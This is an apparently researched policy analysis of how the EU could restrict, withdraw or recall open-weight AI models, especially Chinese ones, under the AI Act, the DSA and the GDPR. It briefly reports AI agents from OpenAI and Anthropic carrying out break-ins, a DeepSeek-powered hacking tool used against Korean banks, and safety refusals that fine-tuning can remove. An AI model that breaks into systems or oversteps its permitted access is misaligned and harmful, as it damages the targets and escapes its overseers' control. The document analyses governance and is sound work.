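On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen). He did not mention that under Article 93 the provider would have to take these steps at the Commission's request. In Austria, Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) presented the Commission's warning as a threat of bans.

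Three days later Regnier said that companies had to prove their services were safe for citizens to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The Act is less strict than this suggests, because providers don't need approval before releasing a model. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that the EU still considered the Act powerful enough and pointed to the threat of massive fines or even bans. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

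As of 6 December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or that it has ordered interim measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies about their agents' break-ins, and that formal proceedings could open that month. If the first request under Article 93 comes out of those cases, it will probably concern models that the companies can switch off themselves, so the courts would not have to decide what a recall means for weights that people have already downloaded.

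## What can be done about copies already in circulation?

When the Commission asks a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, the provider can close the official download page the same day, but copies on other people's machines keep working. The AI Act puts no duties on people who merely host or use someone else's model, so a withdrawal probably does not make their copies unlawful. Repositories, cloud firms and app stores may still drop the model voluntarily, which would end much of the ordinary use of a very large model but would hardly affect a skilled attacker who already has the files.

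### How do copies spread?

People who download a model often copy or change it. Some copy the files to a company server or upload them to another page as a mirror. Others compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which is called quantisation. Tencent's Hy3, released in July 2026, has 299 billion parameters, so it takes up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 150 at half a byte. Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026) shows that official compressed versions followed within eleven days. It also lists a 27-billion-parameter model that fits into 3.9 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

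Users who fine-tune a model publish either a full set of new weights or an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original. Some also merge the weights of two or more related models into a new one. Each result gets its own page and usually its own name.

Alibaba's Qwen is the best-documented Chinese family. 王 (2026), in *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*, an article on a Chinese state-run website, gives figures from a report that Hugging Face published in August 2026:

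| Models | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google's | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta's | 227 million | About 58,000 |

According to the same Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, the Qwen family grew by 180 to 210 repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, about 8,000 new variants appear in six weeks.

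The table leaves out other sites, such as Alibaba's own Chinese repository, ModelScope. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads worldwide in six months. If that is right, about a third or more of those downloads came from outside Hugging Face. But 王 treats the three billion as a cumulative total, which would not support that estimate.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people have a copy. Two billion downloads in seven and a half months is about nine million a day, and many are probably servers fetching the files again each time they start. theCUBE Research reports that, among repositories that state a size, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models with over 100 billion for about 1%. Hy3 had about 11,800 downloads in its first two weeks. A systemic-risk model of that size would probably reach thousands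 of organisations rather than millions, though an attacker needs only one copy.

### Why can't the provider call them back?

Weights are data files, and running them sends nothing to the developer. The developer therefore cannot see who is using a copy, switch it off or install a safer version. It can publish a corrected model, but users decide whether to adopt it. Existing fine-tuned variants keep the faults of the version they were built from.

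A provider does little to stop a model from circulating by deleting its own download page. In August 2024 the American company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working, but other users soon put up mirrors. Copyright complaints have also fallen short. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA weights, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent complaints, but copies kept circulating. A developer that chose the MIT licence would have no grounds for such complaints, because it has given everyone permission to pass the files on.

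Many users never visit the developer's page. In Hugging Face's August data, the third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of Hugging Face's download history, ranks another repackager, lmstudio-community, above DeepSeek and Qwen in one of its lists of developers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) says that modified models stay available because other users re-upload them.

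A copy's origin can also become hard to trace. In November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China warned that companies can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into products without disclosing its origin. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes, for example, that the Composer model in the well-known coding tool Cursor is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model.

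### Notices and orders to repositories

Hugging Face and similar sites fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, point out that the law asserts significant jurisdiction over companies based outside the EU, and Hugging Face has an office in Paris anyway. Its duties as a host come mainly from three articles:

- Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that users have uploaded if it does not know about the content, or removes it promptly after finding out.
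- Under Article 9, a host that receives an order from a national court or authority against specific illegal content must report what it has done about the order.
- Under Article 16, a host must let anyone report illegal content. A notice can end the protection of Article 6, but only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

The AI Act leaves these liability rules untouched, as Article 2(5) in Osborne Clarke's copy confirms.

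None of the three articles creates a power to ban a model. Article 9 of the DSA regulates orders that an authority can already make under another law. The DSA's recital 25, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, accepts that authorities may order a host to remove illegal content even when the host is not liable for it, but such an order also needs a legal basis elsewhere. For a systemic-risk model, the obvious basis is Chapter V of the AI Act, which only the Commission can enforce. Article 9, however, covers orders from national authorities, which have no power over the model under Chapter V. The Commission has power over the model's provider but cannot use Article 9 against the host.

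National law may fill part of this gap. French courts, for example, can order anyone able to help prevent or end harm caused by online content to do so. A claimant would still have to convince the court that the files on a particular page cause harm, which is difficult when those files are a general-purpose model with thousands of harmless uses.

Even with a valid order, the number of copies would be a problem. Notices and orders must identify the exact location of the content, so they must list each mirror separately. The DSA also bars authorities from making a host monitor everything its users upload. A host could use checksums to search for identical files, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the checksums. It could also search for uploads whose pages name the withdrawn model as their origin, but uploaders can leave the name out to avoid removal.

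Hugging Face would probably disable downloads of a model without being ordered to. In 2022, without a court order, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist message board. A company with European customers would find it hard to refuse a reasoned request from the Commission with test results attached.

### Does a withdrawal make other people's copies unlawful?

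The DSA helps only if a copy is illegal content. It defines this broadly, as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity such as selling a product. No court appears to have decided when model weights meet that definition.

An authority could argue that supplying a withdrawn model is such an activity. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a provider to withdraw "the model", which covers more than the provider's own copy. The Act's definition of making available covers any commercial supply of a model, whoever the supplier is. If the definition of withdrawal for AI systems applies to models by analogy, withdrawal aims to keep the model off the market throughout the supply chain. The authority could add that courts should read EU law in a way that makes it effective, and that a withdrawal achieves little if the same file remains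 available elsewhere.

A host would argue that a Commission decision under Article 93 does not bind it, because that article lets the Commission address only providers, and under the EU treaties a decision addressed to a particular company binds only that company. The Act forbids distributors from supplying a high-risk AI system that they have reason to think does not comply, but it contains no such ban for models.

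The host could also point out that the provider committed the breach. Someone who uploads a mirror has no duty to test the model, and the provider's failure to test it does not make the file itself illegal.

The host has the better case, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis and an appeal to effectiveness does not provide one. A commercial host that keeps offering the model after the Commission told it about the withdrawal is in a weaker position than a company that runs its own copy. But a notice would depend on so much disputed law that the host could hardly recognise illegality without a detailed legal examination, so it would probably keep its protection under Article 6 until a court ruled.

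Distributing some copies is illegal for other reasons. An EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking. That might cover a variant fine-tuned for hacking, but it would not cover the general-purpose original.

The legislators could settle the matter with a short rule barring anyone from knowingly supplying a model in the EU in the course of business after the Commission has published the model's withdrawal. The rule should cover compressed copies and close variants, since these carry the same danger. It could leave researchers and private users alone, because searching their computers would be intrusive and would find few of the copies that matter.

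### Cloud firms

When a cloud firm only rents out servers on which customers run their own copies, it normally does not know which models it is storing, and Article 6 protects it. If the firm offers a model as a paid API, as Microsoft and Amazon did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, it can hardly claim that it is only storing a customer's files, because it chose the model itself.

Losing Article 6 protection matters to a cloud firm only if another law makes its service unlawful, and the AI Act does not clearly do so. Under the Act, the developer remains the provider, and the cloud firm has no duties for supplying the model commercially.

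Persuasion may work well with the largest cloud firms, since they earn a lot of money in Europe and can switch off a model for every EU customer at once. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers hosted use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many model hosts. Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Their share of all hosted AI use is probably much lower, because that figure leaves out closed models and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. Some of the traffic also goes to the Chinese developers' own servers, which a European cloud firm cannot switch off. There appear to be no public figures on how much European use each cloud firm handles.

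### App stores and the developer's own chatbot

App stores are also hosts. Eurojust (2022), the EU agency for judicial cooperation, gives Apple's App Store and Google Play as examples of online platforms. Both are large enough for the Commission to supervise directly under the DSA, and they must assess and reduce the risk that they spread illegal content. But they can dispute that an app is illegal. *DeepSeek and the China data question* (Christakis) describes how they did so when they declined a German regulator's request to remove the DeepSeek app.

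The AI Office has a firmer basis for acting against the app's developer, because a chatbot is an AI system. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Office's new powers over such systems start on 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office is the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The main exceptions are regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, and certain systems of police forces, border authorities, financial institutions and courts. The Office also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model.

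artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. It can order a company to open up the system, explain it and preserve documents, and it can charge the company for the cost of the investigation. After finding a breach, it can order the company to correct it, whereas for a model it can only request measures. If the company does nothing, the AI Office can restrict or withdraw the system itself, after notifying the authorities of the countries concerned.

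The AI Office's powers also extend to other companies. If nothing else will eliminate a serious risk, it can require the removal of content about the product from a website or app, or a warning to users there. If that fails, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the site or app. These powers apply to an "online interface", which the EU's product rules (EUR-Lex, 2024) define as one run by or on behalf of an economic operator, such as a manufacturer or distributor. That clearly covers the developer's own website, but an independent app store might object that its pages fall outside the definition.

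These powers enforce the rules for AI *systems*. For example, a chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine and must not manipulate them in ways the Act prohibits. If its developer never tested whether the underlying model could help with cyberattacks, the developer has breached the rules for models, but that breach does not by itself make the chatbot unlawful. The AI Office would need to find a separate breach in the chatbot before it could order it off the market.

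Article 75 also applies only within the developer's own group. If a German company puts the same weights into a chatbot, a German authority normally supervises the result. If a company fine-tunes Chinese weights and then builds an app on them, it is less clear who supervises, because that depends on whether the fine-tuning was extensive enough to make the company the model's provider.

### Companies that build on the model or use it

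National authorities supervise most AI systems, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach must require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails, the authority can itself take the system off the national market.

Here too, authorities can act only if the system itself breaks a rule. An accounting program can comply with every rule for AI systems even if the model inside it has been withdrawn for helping hackers. The rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, will give authorities more grounds to act, but only from December 2027. They require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a company will struggle to demonstrate for a system built on a model that the Commission has found dangerous.

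The threat of liability may lead companies to stop using a withdrawn model sooner. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety interventions by authorities. An injured customer could therefore cite the withdrawal when arguing that software still containing the model is defective. Companies would still need time to switch, since the American committee chairmen estimate that replacing a model's derivatives can take months of work.

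A company that runs the model only for its own staff is harder to act against. The Act's duties for users concern AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, and purely personal use is exempt. Other laws apply in some sectors. For example, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires organisations such as energy suppliers and hospitals to manage security risks from their suppliers, and national authorities can give them binding instructions. An authority could order a power company to remove an easily hijacked model from its network. Such an order would not help against a model whose main danger is that it explains how to make a weapon. Public bodies are the simplest case, because a government can forbid its own staff to use a model.

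These measures fail if users do not know which model they have. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unknowingly adopting Chinese models through software that relies on them. A withdrawal notice would have to reach the software's maker, which would then have to tell its customers.

### A withdrawal six weeks after release

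Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou releases a systemic-risk model on 1 March 2027. It publishes the weights under the MIT licence, sells API access and offers a chatbot app. The AI Office tests the weights and finds that the model can plan and carry out attacks on hospital networks. On 12 April, which would be very fast, the Commission asks the provider to withdraw and recall the model, and the provider complies at once.

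If downloads from the official page continued at the rate of Hy3's first two weeks, the page would have recorded about 35,000 by then. If one in ten of those downloads left a lasting copy with a different person or organisation, there would be 3,500 copies. Even if nine out of ten holders deleted theirs in response to the recall notice, 350 copies would remain, not counting any mirrors or variants.

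| Copy or service | What happens after 12 April | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's API | Stops for EU customers | The provider |
| The developer's chatbot | Stops in the EU, or switches to another model | The provider |
| The official download page | Closes to EU visitors, perhaps to everyone | The provider |
| Mirrors and variants on Hugging Face | Stay up until Hugging Face removes them | Hugging Face, unless a court orders removal |
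| APIs run by cloud firms | Probably stop within weeks | Each cloud firm |
| European software that contains the model | Continues until its makers switch models | The makers, unless the software breaks a rule of its own |
| Copies on company and university servers | Continue | Each organisation |
| ModelScope and hosts outside the EU | Continue | Each host |
| Copies held by criminals | Continue | The criminals |

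Some adapters would also fail, because they load the original weights from the official page, but their users could point them to a mirror.

Many people would keep running the model for ordinary reasons. Companies that keep confidential data on their own servers may have no replacement ready. Researchers need the exact version they used in order to reproduce their results, and they rely heavily on Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 22% of the papers that used a single model family used Qwen. Hobbyists with powerful computers might keep a compressed version because they like it.

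If the provider ignored the Commission, its API, chatbot and download page would also stay open. The Commission would then depend on Hugging Face, the cloud firms and the app stores to restrict access. They could remove the most convenient ways to get the model, but they could not take down the provider's own website.

### Does removal reduce the risk?

The case for removal is that most people use whatever is easiest to find. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads each. A variant on an obscure page would probably attract few users even if it worked just as well. Size also limits who can run a copy. At 150 gigabytes, a compressed Hy3 is too big for almost any personal computer, so most people who want to use such a model have to rent access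 from someone an authority can contact.

These figures show that downloads are concentrated on a few models, but not how many independent hosts keep copies of each one. That number determines how easily a model survives removal, and it is likely to be large for a popular model.

The opposing view is that withdrawing a model least affects the most dangerous users. The American committee chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Withdrawing the model could not have stopped the attack if the attacker ran downloaded weights, though DeepSeek could have closed the account if the tool used its API.

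Falling use can be a misleading measure of how many dangerous users remain. Suppose 10,000 people and organisations use a model, and ten of them intend serious harm. Removing the model from the major hosts cuts the total to 500, but nine of the ten still use it because they had already saved a copy. The total number of users has fallen by 95%, but the number who intend serious harm has fallen by only 10%.

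How much removing copies helps depends on the harm. If a model leaks its users' data, follows instructions hidden in emails or spreads false claims, the damage grows with the number of ordinary users, and removal would prevent most of it. A biological attack needs only one capable group, so it could still happen even if few copies remained. Crimes by unskilled people fall in between, because many of them depend on services that others have set up and may give up if those services disappear.

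Removing a model's official files can also endanger users, because more of them would end up with copies from strangers. Christakis reports that security researchers found altered versions of R1 that could run hidden code when loaded. Cloud firms can filter requests and notice suspicious customers, which nobody can do for a private copy. For a moderate risk, the Commission would often do better to ask cloud firms to add filters and leave the model available.

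Those who want action before release are largely right about models that can help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Once such a model is out, the AI Office should still ask the major hosts to remove it, but should spend more effort on protecting the likely targets. If the Office's tests show that the model can break into a particular hospital system, it should tell the system's maker the same day, because a security update will also stop attackers whose copies nobody can find.

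## How have foreign developers responded so far?

Chinese developers have published very little of what the AI Act requires, and none of them has signed the Code of Practice. Some test their models for dangers and report part of the results, apparently for their own reasons. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, so the best evidence of how such a company reacts to European regulators comes from data protection law, where authorities in more than ten EU countries have taken up DeepSeek's case since January 2025.

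### DeepSeek and the data protection authorities

These authorities were applying the GDPR, which governs what data DeepSeek's chatbot collects from users and where the company stores it. The GDPR does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But like the AI Act, it covers companies abroad that serve people in the EU, and it requires most of them to appoint a representative there.

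Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them, according to the Garante's subsequent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025).

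The Garante confirmed that the app was no longer in the stores, but found that the website still worked and that people who had already registered could log in. On 30 January, two days after its first letter, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It listed breaches including poor information for users, weak security, failure to cooperate and the lack of an EU representative. Its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory". Christakis and Raj report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the ban was still in force in January 2026.

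By mid-February 2025, authorities in Ireland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Croatia, Poland and Germany were questioning DeepSeek or examining its service, and consumer groups had complained in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. A company with its main office in the EU normally deals with one lead authority, but DeepSeek had no office there, so many authorities could act at once. Some regulators also warned the public, and Luxembourg's regulator advised people not to install even the model's files on their computers.

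The fastest result came from Greece, whose authority ordered DeepSeek on 21 May to appoint a representative in the EU. A week later DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter's company in Vienna. The authority closed that part of its investigation the next day, just under four months after the Italian order.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) says it gave DeepSeek a choice on 6 May: remove its app from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. On 27 June she instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using the notice procedure in Article 16 of the Digital Services Act.

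Both companies refused to block it. In her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, Berlin data protection commissioner Kamp announced that she would use the app stores' internal complaint procedure and might then go to an out-of-court dispute body. Such a body cannot bind the two companies, so the app could stay in the stores even if she won. No outcome appears to be public.

The notice also depended on a disputed point of law. Kamp argued that DeepSeek was transferring data to China without the safeguards in Article 46 of the GDPR. Christakis and Raj doubt this, because under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines a company abroad that collects data directly from Europeans is not legally "transferring" it. DeepSeek's other duties would still apply. Kamp could answer that DeepSeek passed the data on to separate Chinese processors, which may well count as a transfer. The Cross-Border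 Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices make Apple and Google judge complex disputes, and that an app could become illegal in one member state but remain lawful in another.

### Why did South Korea get more?

DeepSeek was far more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted to the privacy regulator that it had overlooked Korean law when it launched worldwide. On 15 February 2025 it suspended new downloads at the regulator's recommendation, and by the end of the month it had appointed a local representative. It then added an age check, let users keep their conversations out of training, and stopped passing their prompts to another Chinese company. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

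DeepSeek's main response in Europe was to rewrite its privacy policy. The December 2024 version was available only in English and did not mention the GDPR. By December 2025, the policy gave a legal basis for each use of Europeans' data, described their rights and stated that the company stores the data in China. It still gave Europeans no clear way to opt out of having their conversations used for training, which Koreans had been able to do since March.

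Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for why DeepSeek responded differently to Korean and European regulators. The Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement, Korean law had stricter rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than that of any single EU country. The second explanation is weak, since South Korea tightened those rules in April, after DeepSeek had appointed its representative. The regulators' methods also differed. The Korean regulator worked with the company for weeks, while the Italian one imposed a ban within two days, although DeepSeek's flat denial had left it little to negotiate. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and may have been unable to answer every regulator. With one company and so few regulators, nobody can say which of these factors mattered most.

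European pressure had little visible effect on DeepSeek's growth outside Europe. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, while use remained low in Europe and North America. Bans and warnings probably contributed to the low use, but Europeans and Americans also had ChatGPT and other good alternatives.

The bans did not affect the downloadable weights, because people who run R1 on their own computers send DeepSeek no data. Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out. That figure does not separate out European downloads.

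### Which lessons apply to testing?

The Greek order suggests that the AI Office should begin with demands that a company can meet quickly and cannot easily dispute. It could ask for the name of an authorised representative, a training summary or a model's compute figure, since each of these either exists or does not. A demand for better cyberattack tests is closer to what Berlin wanted, because it is expensive to meet and companies can argue about what is adequate.

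DeepSeek told the Garante that it had never entered the Italian market while its website was serving Italians, and the claim failed within a day. A developer that sells API access to customers in Milan but denies being on the EU market should expect the same result under the AI Act.

But complying with data protection law took little work. DeepSeek published a new privacy policy with a European section about two weeks after the Italian ban. A serious evaluation for biological or cyber risks takes specialists, time and computing power, and it may reveal something the company would prefer not to know. Any national data protection authority could also act against DeepSeek under the GDPR, so Greece could succeed while Ireland's inquiry produced no public result. Under the AI Act, no national authority can step in if the Commission gives a developer low priority.

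### Who has signed the Code of Practice?

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. The European Commission's list of September 2026 is shorter, with 21:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER from the United States, and Cohere from Canada;
- the European developers Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI;
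- AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias, most of them small.

xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed the code, and neither has any Chinese developer.

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta is more exposed to enforcement than a laboratory in Hangzhou because it has a large European business and an Irish subsidiary, so it would need a satisfactory answer if the Commission asked how it had tested a systemic-risk model.

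A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties. It gives up the lighter supervision that signatories receive and a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and signatories discuss how to apply the Code. However, it avoids having to submit a Model Report. That is a considerable advantage for a Chinese developer, which might need Beijing's approval to give such a report to a foreign authority.

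The absence of Chinese names from the Code is weak evidence about safety, because its safety chapter matters only to providers of systemic-risk models, and several Chinese developers may not have such a model. But the same companies also did not sign a much less demanding EU code on labelling AI-generated content. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that about 190 organisations signed that code, including Meta. The only Chinese signatory it could identify was Lenovo, a computer maker.

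### What have Chinese developers published about safety?

The five best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models have each done something, but the results are uneven:

| Developer | Published safety work | Training summary required by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Safety results for R1, eight months after its release | None found |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, a model that flags unsafe prompts and answers | None found |
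| Moonshot | Red-teaming results for Kimi K2; hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro | None found |
| Z.ai | A promise in 2024 to publish a safety framework | None found |
| MiniMax | The same promise | Published |

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and MiniMax made their promise under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories were to explain by February 2025 at what point they would consider a model too dangerous to release. None of the five developers appears to have published such an explanation. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's safety index gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai no grade above D. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and grades harshly (its best grade was a C+), but the leading American companies scored much higher than the Chinese ones.

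There is also no public record of any of the five notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model or answering the requests of 24 August 2026 that Mätzler describes. Neither the provider nor the Commission has to announce a notification when it is made, and the Commission has not yet published the official list of such models, so a company may have complied without the public knowing.

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, from July 2025, is typical of these disclosures. The company tested its own model and three Chinese rivals with harmful requests, some of them disguised, and reported how often each model responded safely. The requests covered cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. This is real adversarial testing, but it measures whether a model refuses, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The tests do not show how much the model could help an attacker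 who has removed the refusals.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, and that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The EU had not ordered the change, and no public evidence connects it with the AI Act.

Filtering the training data was a sensible measure for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never acquired unless someone supplies the material again. But the effect was modest. The previous model scored 33%, and the new one scored 81%. Without the filtering it would have scored 90.5%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the increase. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers.

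If K3.1 Pro carries systemic risk, Moonshot would also have to explain why 81% is acceptable and assess dangers other than hacking. Still, Moonshot measured a dangerous capability, acted on the result and told the public, which is the core of what Article 55 requires. It released the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders therefore had twelve days to test the model through Moonshot's own service before it became impossible to recall.

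### What does a developer gain by complying?

Whether a foreign developer complies depends mostly on whether it sells anything in Europe. Suppose that adequate tests and documentation for a model cost €3 million. A developer with €40 million in yearly sales to EU customers would lose more than 13 times the cost of complying if it had to leave the market for a year. A developer with no European business risks only a fine. If the fine were €15 million, complying would be cheaper only if the developer thought it had more than a 20% chance of ever paying the fine. For a company with no plans to enter Europe, the chance is probably much lower.

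Releasing weights costs such a company almost nothing, since Hugging Face stores the files. Developers around the world try the model, improve it and make it better known. The company gets these benefits even if it has no contracts in Europe.

Alibaba has more to lose. 虎嗅网 reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its software for managing products from design to disposal. Siemens could make test results a condition of the contract. It might well get them sooner than the Commission would, because it is a customer rather than a foreign authority. Other large European buyers could do the same, but a small firm that downloads Qwen for free has no contract to negotiate.

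### What does China require?

Chinese developers are used to regulatory review before launch. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

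China's rules are stricter than the AI Act in one respect, since the Act lets a provider release a model without anyone's approval. But most of the 31 risks in China's rules concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information, so a model could pass the tests even if it were very good at hacking. The rules apply to services for the public in China, not to downloads hosted abroad, so a developer could publish weights for foreigners without taking these tests.

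The same regulator controls what data may leave the country and can order products off the market. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the regulator has questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of sending their customers' requests to its Claude models to harvest the answers, in about 190 million exchanges. The regulator wants to know whether Chinese users' data reached Anthropic that way. A company under investigation for letting data go abroad will presumably be more reluctant to send its test logs to the AI Office.

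China may also restrict exports of the models themselves. A 虎嗅网 commentary says the government is considering limits on the most advanced ones, and warns that a developer running its model on EU servers may already have to check whether it needs an export licence. It suggests that signing EU codes and promoting open weights in Europe could hasten such limits. Signing a labelling code seems unlikely to have that effect, but detailed evidence that a model can attack computer networks might persuade Beijing that the model is a strategic asset.

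Export limits would slow the spread of new copies, but the AI Office would also lose its best source of evidence, because it could no longer download a Chinese model and test it without permission.

### Models that no government can switch off

European companies have their own reasons to want Chinese weights, including lower costs and independence from the United States. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, according to 虎嗅网. Independence became urgent in June 2026, when an American order cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can't be cut off this way. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a country able to cut off access overnight would harm its customers and its own AI companies.

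Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, considers Chinese open models more attractive to Europe than ever but warns that Europe cannot rely on them. Beijing cannot take back weights that a company has already downloaded, but it could cut off access to later versions, and a model that receives no updates soon falls behind.

This makes enforcement awkward for the Commission. A manufacturer that chose Qwen so that no foreign government could cut it off would not welcome a withdrawal request from Brussels. It could keep using its copy, but its lawyers and customers might not let it. Christakis and Raj similarly argue that European regulators may have deepened Europe's dependence on American companies by keeping out DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. The Commission should take this dependence seriously when a model's risk is moderate, but it is a poor reason to tolerate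 a model that can attack hospitals.

The United States opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it slows innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged this resistance but promised to keep seeking an international agreement and enforcing the EU's rules. American pressure could indirectly help Chinese developers. If the Commission fines only companies with assets in the EU, most of them will be American, and the US government can complain of discrimination. But if the Commission is lenient with American companies to avoid a dispute, it can hardly be strict with DeepSeek.

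### How could the EU close the gap?

One proposal is that public bodies could refuse to buy software built on a systemic-risk model unless adequate test results for that model are public. The seller is usually a European company, so nobody would have to enforce the requirement in China. Governments already restrict what their staff may use. Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have barred DeepSeek from official devices or state administration, and US Department of Energy rules led the University of Idaho to ban even downloadable models on equipment the department owns.

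The condition would punish the wrong company. A software firm in Lyon that uses an Alibaba model cannot make Alibaba publish its tests, and it would lose the contract to a competitor that uses an American model. The EU could avoid much of this by accepting tests from any qualified laboratory. When a model's weights are open, European firms could share the cost of one good evaluation that every buyer could rely on. The condition would still not affect criminals and private users.

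Other reformers want to put duties on hosts such as Hugging Face. The Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's contact details before the trader may sell. A similar rule could require hosts to check that a very large model comes with the name of a representative and a summary of its tests. Any host can check whether a document is present, whereas the case in which Apple and Google rejected Berlin's notice depended on a difficult legal question.

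A developer that disliked this rule could publish its weights elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's ModelScope. Europeans would still download them, and the EU would have driven the models away from a host that has a Paris office and has cooperated in the past. The rule would therefore have to be light and apply only to the few models above the threshold. Even then, some developers would probably leave.

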